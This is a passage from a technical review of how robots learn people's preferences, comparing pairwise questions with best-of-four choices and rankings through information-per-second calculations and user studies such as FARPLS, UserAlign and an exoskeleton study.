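The fixed time $f$ covers steps that happen once per question, such as waiting for it to load and clicking an answer. The person spends $v$ seconds looking at each of the $k$ paths and $c$ seconds on each of $m$ comparisons. Choosing between two paths takes one comparison. Choosing the best of four takes three if the person compares each new path with the best so far, and ranking four takes six if they pick the best remaining path each time.

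If both questions supply as much information as they can, naming the best of four beats a pair when

$$\frac{2}{f + 4v + 3c} > \frac{1}{f + 2v + c}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad f > c$$

Four paths take twice as long to view as two and supply twice as many bits, so viewing time doesn't affect which set supplies more bits per second. The set of four supplies more only if the fixed time is longer than the time for one comparison.

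The fixed time can be long. In an earlier experiment with the Fetch robot that Bıyık and colleagues describe in the 2020 paper, the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each pair, and several participants complained about the wait. The last column of the next table uses 45 seconds as the fixed time. The other times are invented: 4 seconds per comparison throughout, a fixed time of 2 seconds in the first two columns, and viewing times of 2 seconds for a route on a map and 15 seconds for a video. The entries are seconds per bit, so lower is better.

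| Question | Bits | Map | Video | Video, 45-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 1.00 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 79.0 |
| Best of three | 1.58 | 10.1 | 34.7 | 61.8 |
| Best of four | 2.00 | 11.0 | 37.0 | 58.5 |
| Ranking of four, as in the delivery example | 2.50 | 13.6 | 34.4 | 51.6 |
| Ranking of four, at its upper limit | 4.58 | 7.4 | 18.8 | 28.1 |

Pairs, best-of-three and best-of-four choices are nearly equal in speed without the long wait. The larger sets are clearly faster when the wait is included, because the person waits fewer times for the same amount of information. A computer might take even longer to choose four paths, though, which would shrink the advantage. Rankings are much faster than the other options if they supply close to the maximum possible information. If they supply only 2.5 bits, they are the slowest option when the paths are shown on a map and about as fast as the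 others on video.

Repeating the preferred path in the next question, as the Waterloo system does, favours pairs. If the person doesn't need to look at that path again, they view one path for a pair and three for a set of four. A set of four then takes less time per bit only if $f > v + c$. In the video example with the short fixed time, a pair would take 21 seconds per bit and a best-of-four choice would take 29.5.

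The robot could make this trade-off itself. In *Asking Easy Questions*, the robot subtracts a penalty, such as one for the time it takes to answer, from each question's information gain before choosing. It stops when every question's penalty is larger than its information gain. If a designer considers one bit worth a minute of the person's time, the penalty for a pair that takes 10 seconds to compare is 0.17 bits. The robot would then show B and D for 0.59 bits, but would not ask a later question that offers 0.1 bits.

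The same calculation could let a robot decide whether to show two or four paths each time it asks, although Bıyık and colleagues only tested it with pairs. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a similar rule for robots that can ask for either a preference or a demonstration. It also needs the designer to specify how much cost a given amount of information justifies.

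### What mistakes do to the count

A wrong answer does more harm than the error rate suggests, because the robot can't tell which answers are wrong. If a person answers pairs correctly with probability $p$ and both answers are equally likely beforehand, each answer carries

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 90% accuracy that is 0.53 bits, and at 80% it is only 0.28. Twice as many mistakes therefore cut the information almost in half, and the robot needs nearly twice as many questions to make up for it.

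A person picking the best of four paths can make more mistakes than a person comparing two and still give the robot as much information. If errors are spread evenly over the three wrong paths, an accuracy of about 66% is enough to match the 0.53 bits from a pair at 90%. Part of the reason is that guessing is right only 25% of the time with four paths, compared with 50% with two. But a set of four usually takes longer to judge. If it takes twice as long, the answer has to provide twice as much information to match the pair's bits per minute, which requires an accuracy of about 83%.

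Errors are least informative when they are spread evenly among the wrong paths, and people are more likely to mistake a close runner-up for the best path. Someone who always narrows four paths down to the right two and then guesses is correct only half the time, but still gives the robot one bit of information, as much as a perfect answer about a pair. The calculation leaves out shortcuts, such as rejecting every path with a crossing, which bias the robot's estimate.

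In the first section's example, the person with a weight of 30 picked the best path 73% of the time from a pair, 68% from four paths with the same $\beta$, and 50% from four with $\beta$ halved. If errors are spread evenly over the other paths, each answer gives the robot 0.16, 0.60 and 0.21 bits, respectively. If comparing four paths takes twice as long as comparing two, the robot learns much more from four in the same time when people stay equally careful, but less when $\beta$ halves. The surveys in the previous section don't show which case is closer to the truth for robot users.

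In their 2019 paper, Wilde and colleagues simulated the effect of mistakes when people compare two paths. The robot had up to 30 questions to learn someone's preferred route through an industrial facility with 26 to 52 constraints. It settled on the right path in 80% of trials when 10% of the answers were wrong, but in only 42% when 20% were wrong. With volume removal, the success rate fell from just under 45% to 20%. This drop fits the amount of information the answers can carry, since 30 answers carry at most 16 bits with 10% errors and about 8 bits with 20%. With 20% errors, it would take about 57 answers to carry as much information as 30 answers with 10% errors.

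People's errors hurt the Waterloo robot's learning much more than a wrong estimate of the error rate did. When the robot was set to assume an accuracy 10 percentage points too high or too low, it learned almost as well as when it was given the true figure. But when people were right only 70% of the time, it made little progress on the largest set of constraints within 20 questions, even when it was given the correct accuracy. If the same is true when people choose among more than two paths, a designer can use a rough value of $\beta$ for four paths, but needs to know whether people are still choosing carefully.

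The extra bits in the error-free count can largely disappear when answers are noisy. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) examines how many questions a computer needs to find a nearly best item when people answer according to the logit formula and the computer doesn't know how the items are related. Asking for the best of a larger set reduces that number by at most a constant factor, however large the set is. Asking people to rank their top few choices reduces it more. A robot that knows the features of its paths has more information than this computer, so it might still benefit from larger sets.

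### Learning which path is best

So far the robot has been trying to learn the weights, but the person only cares about how it behaves. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* describes a rule for choosing pairs based on behaviour. The robot considers pairs of paths that are each the best choice for some plausible weights. It then shows the person the pair for which mistaking one set of weights for the other would worsen its behaviour the most.

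Suppose the weight is either 10 or 30. At 10, paths C and D tie for best with a cost of 85, and at 30, path B is best with a cost of 100. If the robot settled on D when the true weight was 30, its path would have a cost of 145, which is 45% above the best. With C, the cost would be only 25% above the best. If the robot settled on B when the true weight was 10, the cost would be 18% above the best. The rule therefore picks B and D, the same pair that information gain picked in the earlier table. When confusing two paths would lead to a large excess cost, people also tend to find them easy to compare, because the paths have to differ a lot in cost.

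Wilde, Kulić and Smith compared the rule with information gain in three sets of simulations, each with 10 pairwise comparisons and 200 repetitions. They measured how easy the questions were by calculating the chance that a simulated person would pick the better path.

| Task | Maximum regret | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | 94% | 84% |
| Driving, more features | 96% | 92% |
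| Mobile robot, 19 features | 99% | 99% |

In the simple driving task, both rules led to equally good driving by the end, although information gain produced more accurate weights. In the mobile robot task, the robot found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions with maximum regret. With information gain, its paths still had an average excess cost of about 15% after eight questions. The robot learned the 19 weights equally badly with both rules, so it could find the best path without knowing the weights well.

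The choice formula again supplied all the answers, so these percentages don't measure how easy people would find the questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) describes both maximum regret and information gain as producing easy questions. The comparison in the driving tasks was slightly uneven, because maximum regret chose from paths that were each the best for some weights, while information gain chose from random paths.

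With larger sets, much of the extra information in a ranking is about the weights rather than the robot's behaviour. Knowing which path someone ranks third and which fourth helps narrow down the weights, but it may not change which path the robot should drive. In the Waterloo example, too, naming the best path was enough.

In 2024, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues made a similar criticism of information gain in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, calling it "flawed" because different weights can lead to the same behaviour. Maximum regret avoids this problem, but the robot must be able to work out the best path for any set of weights, which can be slow or impractical. In their method, the designer defines when two sets of weights agree, for instance when they rank paths in the same order. The robot then asks the question that should leave the remaining plausible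 weights in closest agreement.

Ellis and colleagues tested this with simulated people who answered about 95% of pairs correctly. In one task, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers checked whether the preferences carried over to a different model of arm. All three versions of their method did better than information gain.

Informative questions can also make the robot look as if it isn't learning. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that information gain favours paths that tie under the robot's current estimate, even if both are bad. A delivery robot that has almost settled on a weight of 20 might compare a 200-second route with no crossings to a 60-second route with seven. For each route, the time plus the weighted crossings comes to about 200, twice the total for path A or B. The person's answer would help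 refine the robot's estimate of the weight, but after a long session they would still be choosing between two bad routes.

*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) raises the related concern that questions chosen purely for information can mislead people about what the robot has learned. It proposes choosing some questions to show what the robot currently believes, and asking more of these as the robot becomes surer of the person's preferences. Dennler and colleagues instead look for paths that the person will probably like and can easily tell apart. Both approaches give up some information per answer, and a count of bits would show that loss but not the benefits.

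## Robot studies that tested groups and rankings against pairs

Few researchers have had the same people teach a robot with pairs and then with larger sets. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues had ten people train a simulated robot twice, for 21 minutes each time. In one session people compared two motions at a time, and in the other they could compare whole groups. Participants gave 86.7% more preferences with the group tool and their robots scored higher on average, but they found the pairwise tool easier to use.

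### Comparing two groups of motions

All ten participants were experts who used reinforcement learning in their daily work. In reinforcement learning, software learns a behaviour by trial and error, with a reward formula scoring each attempt. Here the software learned the formula from the participants' preferences. The robot, called Hopper, is a single leg with three joints. The researchers told participants to prefer motions that carried it to the right and, if two were about equal, the one that kept it higher. Almost every question therefore had a correct answer, so the researchers could count mistakes. Everyone practised for 30 minutes first. Participants could still be expected to do better on their second tool simply from practice, so the researchers balanced which tool came first.

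With the pairwise tool, the software picked two clips and the person chose one or stated no preference. The group tool opened with a round chart of all the robot's recent motions, with similar ones next to each other. The person could click an inner segment to select one motion or an outer segment to select a whole cluster. A second panel then showed the videos in two selected groups, and the person could remove clips or move them between groups before choosing the group that was closer to the goal. Lines on the chart marked comparisons the person had already made and ones the software suggested.

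The software turns each answer about groups into several preferences about single motions. It pairs motions from the preferred group with motions from the other group until every motion has appeared at least once, so two groups of four give four preferences. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried all 16 possible pairs, but the robot often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

A correct answer about groups can still produce a wrong preference between individual paths. For a person who considers a crossing as bad as 30 extra seconds, delivery paths B and C have scores of 100 and 125, and paths A and D have scores of 110 and 145, where lower is better. The person rightly prefers the first group, which has the lower average. If the software pairs B with A and C with D, both of the preferences it infers are correct. If it pairs B with D and C with A, it wrongly infers that the person prefers C to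 A. Grouping similar motions reduces the problem, as does removing the odd one out.

Even so, Kompatscher and colleagues found slightly fewer wrong preferences with the group tool, 10.8% compared with 12.8% with pairs. The robots' average reward was 1043 with groups and 648 with pairs, and seven of the ten participants trained a better robot with groups. The researchers don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant, because the sample was small.

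Participants rated the group tool more efficient and more useful. Nine said it gave them more control, and one described the pairwise tool as "slightly boring and repetitive". But another found pairs more efficient because there were only three possible answers. The participant who trained the best robot in the study called pairs "less cognitively demanding".

These comments support the claim that comparing two paths is easier, but the results suggest that people can get more done in the same time by answering harder questions. People without this expertise, or without half an hour of practice, might not do as well.

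### Grouping and browsing

The group tool also gave people an overview of the robot's behaviour and let them choose what to compare. On average, participants found about a third of their comparisons by browsing and took the rest from the software's suggestions. The experiment didn't test groups without the overview, or the overview with pairs only, so it can't show which feature helped.

Kompatscher and colleagues separated the two in simulations of six tasks. One simulated user compared pairs chosen by the software, another compared groups chosen by the software, and a third chose its own groups. The last column of the table shows scores from a second test, in which all three users gave the same number of preferences. These scores are on a common scale for all six tasks.

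| Simulated user | Preferences given, on average | Reward compared with pairs | Score with equal numbers of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Groups chosen by the software | 1,209 | 41% higher | 0.00 |
| Groups chosen by the user | 690 | 69% higher | 0.92 |

The 41% gain from grouping alone could be due to chance, but the 69% gain is statistically significant. With equal numbers of preferences, groups chosen by the software did significantly worse than pairs. Grouping therefore seems to help only by producing more preferences, each less useful than a direct comparison. Groups chosen by the user scored higher than pairs even with equal numbers of preferences, but that difference could be due to chance.

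Letting a person choose the comparisons can help because the software doesn't know which ones matter for the goal. Early in training, Hopper mostly falls. If the person only says that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. To teach it to move, the person also needs to say that crawling forward is better than lying still.

The simulation probably overstates this benefit. The simulated user had access to the true reward of every group and could spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best, whereas a person has to find good and bad motions by watching them. The simulation also left out viewing time. Two groups of three contain six clips and yield three preferences, the same two clips per preference as pairs. Grouping saves a person time only if they make fewer decisions or watch each clip less carefully.

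This study also doesn't show that people would do well at picking the best of four paths, because comparing two groups is still a choice between two things. It better supports giving people an overview and some control, which could work with pairs too. Researchers could test this by turning off the groups, since the tool already lets people select single motions.

### Rankings that people rated as easier than pairs

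Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, directly compared pairs with rankings, using images instead of robot paths. They recruited 21 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants chose AI-generated magazine covers of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama to match the balance of realism and vivid colour in an editor's description.

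Each participant tried four ways of giving feedback: picking the better of two images, ranking a full set, ranking only their top three, and using sliders to set a minimum and a preferred level for each quality. The sliders were part of the researchers' own system, Active-C-MoSH. In a survey afterwards, participants rated each method from 1 to 5, with higher effort scores meaning more mental effort.

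| Method | Mental effort | Ability to express preferences | Trust | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3.50 | 11.5 |
| Pairs | 2.75 | 3.20 | 3.83 | 2.8 |
| Top-three ranking | 3.00 | 3.58 | 4.00 | 16.7 |
| Sliders | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.50 | 9.7 |

People rated full rankings as less effort than pairs, the opposite of what Wilde and colleagues assumed in 2019. But Chen and colleagues report testing only the sliders against each of the other methods, not rankings against pairs, and a gap of half a point among 21 people could easily be chance. Some of the results may come from fewer people, because participants could do the study twice and the researchers used only the second attempt for several measures. The ratings are weak evidence that ranking is easier, but they do count against the idea that ranking a handful of images is obviously harder than comparing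 two.

People may also have been rating the whole task instead of a single answer. A ranking was more work, at least in that it took about four times as long as a pair. Part of the extra time was probably typing, since people entered a ranking as comma-separated numbers but answered a pair with one click.

The example in the instructions used five images. If the real rankings also had five, each ranking supplied four non-redundant comparisons and took about 2.9 seconds per comparison, compared with 2.8 seconds for a pair. On this measure, the two formats were about equally fast, although the ranking times varied widely between answers.

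Ranking only the top three took longer than ranking the full set, and people rated it as more effort. Chen and colleagues suggest that choosing which images to rank added an extra step. Asking for less information doesn't necessarily make a question easier, so naming one favourite from five, which the study didn't test, may not be easier than ranking all five.

Chen and colleagues also cite Jamieson and Nowak's theorem as a guide to how much effort a ranking takes, although the theorem is about the number of comparisons a computer needs. Unlike the Waterloo group, they checked their estimate against the times people took. They then reran two of their simulations, using those times to measure the effort each method took. In an engineering design problem, simulated users who compared pairs found an option 97% as good as the best possible, while those who gave full rankings found one 92% as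 good. In a radiotherapy problem, pairs reached 77% and rankings 80%. The results varied too much between runs to show clearly which format was better.

A small test with a real user gave a similar result. A specialist had 30 minutes to plan radiotherapy for each of three past patients, balancing the dose to the tumour against the doses to five healthy areas. On a scale where 1 matches the plan doctors had approved, the specialist averaged 0.80 with pairs, 0.82 with full rankings and 1.11 with the sliders. One person's results are weak evidence, but the choice between pairs and rankings again made little difference. The sliders helped far more, even though the magazine participants had rated them as taking the most effort.

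### Ranking three motions from a real robot

Images are easier to compare than robot motions because a person can take in several at a glance. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) had 14 people rank the motions of two real robots. A robot arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom gestured to show happiness, sadness or anger. Each handover took nine seconds and each gesture five.

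For each question, participants clicked on boxes to play three motions, then dragged the boxes into order. In their 2026 paper, which reports what appears to be the same experiment, Dennler and colleagues say they chose three to limit mental effort and stay within working memory capacity. They cite a 2001 review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, which puts the capacity of short-term memory at about four items. That makes three a sensible choice, but they didn't test it against two or four.

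The experiment instead compared three ways of choosing the motions. One was information gain. Another, CMA-ES, starts with a random sample of motions around a central one. After each ranking, it moves the centre towards the motions the person liked and adjusts how widely it samples. The motions tend to improve over time, but they can become so similar that people struggle to rank them. The researchers' own method, CMA-ES-IG, also moves towards better motions but is designed to keep the ones it shows distinct. In the 2026 version, it draws many candidates, sorts them into as many clusters as there are places on the screen, and shows the motion at the centre of each cluster.

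Distinct motions matter even more for rankings than for pairs, because a person can make more mistakes when ranking. Suppose three paths have costs of 100, 102 and 104. With $\beta = 0.1$, the choice model gives a person a 22% chance of ranking them correctly, barely better than the 17% chance from guessing. If the costs are 100, 120 and 140, the chance rises to 76%. If the person compares only the two best paths, the same change in costs raises the chance of a correct answer from 55% to 88%.

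Participants rated how easy each method was to use, from 0 (hardest) to 8 (easiest). CMA-ES-IG averaged 5.50, information gain 5.13 and CMA-ES 4.87. Only the difference between CMA-ES-IG and CMA-ES was statistically significant, which fits the idea that distinct motions are easier to rank. All three averages were above the midpoint of 4, so people found ranking three motions fairly manageable. The researchers report only the average of the four statements participants rated, so there is no separate score for the statement that teaching the robot "does not require a lot of mental effort".

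Participants ranked information gain last of the three methods, although it had scored higher than CMA-ES for ease of use. They also rated it lowest for how much the robot seemed to change in response to their answers. People may accept somewhat harder questions if they can see the robot improving.

People in an earlier pilot study asked for a way to go back to motions they had already seen, so the researchers added a "Favorite" box that kept one motion available for the rest of the session. The box serves much the same purpose as repeating the preferred path in the Waterloo system. The request also suggests that the task requires people to remember motions, even when they see only three at a time.

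The experiment shows that real people can rank three physical motions, and that the choice of motions affects how easy this is. None of the participants compared pairs, so it can't show whether ranking three motions is more or less demanding than comparing two.

CMA-ES-IG may also reduce waiting between questions. In simulations with 32 features, the computer took about 6.3 seconds to choose a question by information gain and 5 milliseconds with CMA-ES-IG, so showing more than two motions doesn't have to mean a long pause. Waiting was not an issue in the experiment itself, where all three methods took less than a second.

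### Finding one favourite among a thousand

Pairs have a clearer advantage when there are too many options to look through. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) describe UserAlign, a system for personalising the output of AI models. It generates a pool of answers to a request, such as what to cook for dinner, and finds the one that suits the person best. They argue that picking the best from the whole pool becomes impractical as the pool grows, while pairs let the person make "one local decision at a time".

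UserAlign shows the answer it expects the person to like most and the answer that could be better than it by the largest margin. Each choice the person makes rules out some of their possible preferences. In a test with 1,000 answers, the system's final choice after 20 pairs beat the AI model's standard answer 97% of the time. A language model simulated the users, so the test didn't measure how tiring people would find the task.

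Pădurean and colleagues also tested UserAlign with real people, as part of a study with 960 participants. The pools were much smaller, with 20 meal suggestions or 40 images, and people compared 10 pairs for meals and 20 for images. Among those who followed their own tastes, 86% preferred UserAlign's final meal suggestion to the standard one, and 82% preferred its final image. With randomly chosen pairs, the figures were 77% and 79%. Well-chosen pairs work, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to pick a favourite from a larger set, so they didn't measure whether comparing pairs was less of a burden.

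For pools of this size, comparing pairs may not have saved people much reading. Ten pairs contain 20 suggestions, counting repeats, and 20 pairs contain 40 images. People could have looked through the whole pool once in the same number of views, though they would have had to keep track of their favourite.

The argument is much stronger for 1,000 options, since nobody would watch 1,000 robot motions to find the best one. But it only applies to showing the whole pool, not to showing more than two paths. As in the 2018 Waterloo method, a robot could show the current best path with several new ones, and each of these choices would be just as local as a choice between two.

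### Motions that people can't watch together

How people view the options may matter as much as how many there are. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, tested pairs against rating scales with 100 participants. People could play both videos in a pair at the same time, but had to watch the videos one by one when rating them. The researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference in how long the two methods took.

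Routes on a map are more like Chen's magazine covers than the robot arm's handovers because people can see them together. The available evidence gives designers little reason to rule out sets of three to five routes. This evidence is indirect, though, because the covers varied in only two qualities that mattered, while a warehouse route may break several rules at once.

A real robot arm can perform only one motion at a time. A person who watches two nine-second handovers spends 18 seconds and gives the robot one comparison. Watching three takes 27 seconds, and ranking them gives two non-redundant comparisons, or one every 13.5 seconds. If the person has to replay one of the three, viewing takes 36 seconds, or 18 seconds per comparison, the same as for a pair watched without replays.

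People who don't replay the motions have to rely on memory. With four 15-second motions, the first ends 45 seconds before the person can answer, compared with 15 seconds for a pair. If they forget details of the early motions, they may favour the most recent one or judge by whatever stood out.

None of these experiments measured how much accuracy people lose this way. To find out, researchers could ask the same people both pairwise and best-of-four questions about the same robot motions, using one rule to select the motions for both types of question. Half the questions would show the motions together on a screen, and half would show them one after another. If pairs were better only when the motions were shown one after another, designers could use pairs for live demonstrations and larger sets on maps and screens.

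## When the number of pairs becomes the burden

Even when each comparison is easy, answering a long series of them can be exhausting. In the 2026 study *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, ten adults with paralysis compared videos of a kitchen robot two at a time. After 30 minutes they had answered about 41 of the 153 comparisons the method required, and the researchers ended the session to prevent extreme fatigue. The same people took about four minutes to fill in a questionnaire about the robot, and about six to describe what they wanted in their own words.

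### Three ways of asking the same people

The University of Pittsburgh researchers wanted to learn how fast the robot should move, how often it should notify the person and how far away it should stay. Participants watched recordings of the robot fetching objects for a meal. Each person tried all three methods, in varying order.

The questionnaire divided the task into seven contexts, and people chose a level for each setting. In the pairwise method, they chose between two robot configurations at a time. In the free-language method, they watched the task in phases and said or typed whatever they thought, in 4 to 226 words. A language model then turned their remarks into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the person's side.

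| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Free language | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Every pair | 30 min (time limit) | About 41 of 153 comparisons |

Each comparison took about 44 seconds. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

Participants also reported lower workload with free language than with pairs on all six NASA-TLX scales, though the researchers plot these scores without listing the averages. Compared with the questionnaire, free language was less mentally and physically demanding, and people felt they had performed better, but they reported slightly more effort and frustration. The researchers attribute these increases to one participant who was still severely tired from the pairwise session. With ten people, small differences between the two quicker methods could easily be due to chance. The gap between pairs and free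 language is more convincing because free language was also faster.

Physical demand may matter more here than in other studies. Participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* reported that comparisons took almost no physical effort, but they answered only ten per task. Each of the 41 comparisons here needs at least one click, which may take effort for someone with limited use of their arms.

Participants mostly agreed that the settings derived from their remarks suited them. But nobody finished the pairs, so the study had no complete pairwise result for comparison and doesn't show that free language taught the robot as well as pairs would have.

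The questionnaire was the fastest method, perhaps because it asked people to choose behaviour, such as a slow speed, rather than weights. The researchers object that someone has to write a new questionnaire for every new task.

### Where the 153 comparisons come from

With $m$ options, each can appear alongside $m-1$ others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

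$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

Comparing every pair of 18 options takes 153 comparisons. Finding only the best of $m$ options takes $m-1$ comparisons, or 17 for 18 options, if the person answers consistently. The robot keeps the winner of each comparison and drops the loser, and every option except the best has to lose once.

| Options | Every pair | Full order, at least | Best option only |
|---|---|---|---|
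| 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 19 | 8 |
| 18 | 153 | 53 | 17 |
| 40 | 780 | 160 | 39 |

The study's 153 comparisons are probably a total across several contexts rather than the pairs from a single set of 18 options. The Pittsburgh researchers give the formula as the number of comparisons per context, but don't say how many options each context had. If every setting had three levels, such as low, medium and high, a context with one relevant setting would have 3 options and 3 pairs. One with two would have 9 options and 36 pairs, and one with all three would have 27 options and 351 pairs, which is more than 153. Seven contexts could then total 153 only if four had 36 pairs and three had 3. The number fits either explanation, but the per-context wording makes a total across contexts more likely.

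On that reading, finding the best option in every context would take $4 \times 8 + 3 \times 2 = 38$ comparisons. Participants answered about 41 before time ran out, so they could have found the best option in every context if they had been asked different questions and had answered consistently.

Asking about every pair is therefore a harsh test of pairwise comparison, but asking about fewer might not have made it the quickest method. At 44 seconds each, 38 comparisons take about 28 minutes. Even 17 take over 12 minutes, about twice as long as free language and three times as long as the questionnaire. Repeating the winner, as the Waterloo system does, would save some of that time.

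The researchers asked about every pair because they didn't want to assume that preferences form a consistent order. Their example is a person who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. This person could still rank the robots consistently, with fast and talkative first, slow and silent second, slow and talkative third, and fast and silent last, so the example isn't a cycle like the ones Tversky found. Adding up separate scores for speed and silence would get that order wrong, but a designer could fix this by adding a feature for being fast and silent at once, which doesn't require 153 comparisons.

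### Lessons with far fewer comparisons

A robot that knows the features of its options can often need fewer than $m-1$ comparisons, as in Jamieson and Nowak's theorem. The Pittsburgh researchers argue that comparing even well-chosen pairs would be too demanding for people with paralysis, but they didn't test this.

Research on exoskeletons, motorised frames that assist the wearer's movements, gives some idea of how short a lesson can be. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, generated 40 patterns of assistance for each of eight healthy people walking on a treadmill. Trying all 780 pairs would have taken each person almost ten hours, so the software chose 12. For each comparison, the person walked for 20 seconds with one pattern, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with the other.

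Each of these comparisons took 45 seconds, about as long as one in the Pittsburgh study, but all 12 took only nine minutes, plus the time to answer. Ramella and colleagues chose the number and timing after a pilot study, partly to avoid fatigue and partly so that people wouldn't forget the first pattern.

They then compared each person's preferred pattern with altered versions of it. Most people stuck with their original choice, but four of the eight didn't do so consistently when the researchers changed how quickly the assistance built up. Those four may not have cared much about this feature, as the researchers suggest, or 12 comparisons may have been too few to learn their preference for it.

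Other teams have also avoided asking about every pair. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) describes software that searched 15 step lengths, or 105 pairs, in 20 walking trials and found a fairly narrow preferred range after five. People also suggested improvements after each trial, so comparisons alone didn't produce this result. Tung and colleagues asked only six questions per task for robot arms and delivery robots.

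Even a short series of comparisons can be tiring when the person has to walk to try each option. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), people made 20 choices and took a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking. Breaks may keep the answers reliable, but they also lengthen the session.

The number of pairs doesn't show how heavy the burden is unless we also know how long each one takes. Participants in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* answered 40 comparisons, almost as many as the people with paralysis, but finished in under 13 minutes. Their overall workload averaged 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, and frustration averaged 1.6. Each vibration lasted only three seconds, but the two groups of participants also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from the shorter options.

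Even a robot that selects its questions well can need many more comparisons when preferences vary by context. Someone may want different assistance at each walking speed, and a robot that treats every speed separately has to learn their preferences from scratch each time. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a method that uses answers from one condition to inform the estimates for similar ones. The method was tested on existing data from nine healthy adults. For ankle assistance, five trials per condition with sharing worked about as well as an estimated eight without it. For elbow assistance, five with sharing worked about as well as an estimated six without it.

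In simulations where preferences differed sharply, sharing information between conditions made the estimates worse. Baek and colleagues also studied conditions that vary smoothly, such as walking speed and the weight of a load. A kitchen robot's contexts may be less closely related, because someone might want it to move quickly at the counter and slowly beside their wheelchair.

A robot could also account for the growing tedium. The penalty that Bıyık and colleagues subtract from a question's information gain can increase with the number of similar questions the person has already seen. Suppose the penalty starts at 0.1 bits and rises by 0.02 bits with each similar question. A question that provides 0.3 bits would be worth asking at the start, but not after ten others like it.

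### When two videos are already hard to compare

Reducing the number of pairs doesn't help someone who struggles with each one. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, first had 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. Sessions took about 15 minutes on average, or 26 seconds per pair. The researchers then showed each person a recording of their screen and asked what they had been thinking.

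Many participants worked out what they wanted only as they went along. One objected at first to the robot knocking over the can, assuming the robot couldn't pick it up again, but cared less about this after seeing the robot succeed. A robot that learns from answers given before and after such a change will try to fit one set of weights to both.

One participant also overlooked a small collision between the can and the table, and nobody could see how much power the arm used or how hard it gripped. Most considered their criteria in order of priority, starting with safety or efficiency. This resembles the shortcuts Payne saw with larger sets, although these participants had only two options.

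The repetition wore people down as well. One participant called the task "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left.

Lyu and colleagues designed FARPLS (Feature-Augmented Robot trajectory Preference Labeling System) to address these problems. It still shows two videos side by side, but adds buttons that replay important moments, such as a collision or the release of the can. Charts show how each video's most unusual feature compares with the rest of the collection. The system starts with a varied selection of motions so people can see the range before settling on their criteria. It also repeats an earlier pair at regular intervals, then displays encouragement if the two answers match and suggests a rest if they don't.

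The researchers tested FARPLS with 42 new participants, half of whom used a plain interface with the two videos and a progress bar. Each participant compared 105 of the 435 possible pairs of the 30 videos, plus 10 repeats.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total comparison time | 22.5 min | 31.3 min |
| Mental challenge, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
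| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but the difference in mental challenge was not. FARPLS users also found it easier to decide on their criteria.

More consistent answers should teach a robot more. A rough estimate of the gain assumes that a person answers every pair correctly with probability $p$ and that mistakes are independent. Two answers to the same pair then match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The plain interface's match rate of 79% implies that about 88% of answers are correct, and the 89% rate with FARPLS implies about 94%. By the earlier formula for imperfect answers, each answer carries about 0.47 bits with the plain interface and 0.68 with FARPLS.

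FARPLS gets 43% more information per answer than the plain interface and takes 39% more time, so the two teach the robot at about the same speed. But FARPLS would need only about 73 pairs to collect as much information as the plain interface does from 105, so someone bored by repetition might prefer it even if the session is no shorter.

However, consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, because a person who always follows whatever the charts emphasise will be consistent but may not be expressing their own preferences. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a robot on the answers, so they couldn't check whether it learned better. They also changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the charts, the replay buttons, the order or the messages helped most.

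People may not notice how much they miss. Of the 21 participants with the plain interface, 18 overlooked power use, 14 overlooked contact force and 8 overlooked the angle between the gripper and the can. Yet both groups rated themselves similarly likely to overlook details, and their confidence in their answers didn't differ significantly. A designer who only asks people whether two videos are easy to compare could therefore get a misleadingly favourable answer.

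Lyu and colleagues identified 11 features that people might consider in these videos. Multiplying options by features, a simple measure from research on information overload, gives 22 pieces of information for two videos and 20 for four delivery routes with five features each. This measure ignores how easy each feature is to see, but two complex motions could plausibly be harder to judge than four simple lines on a map.

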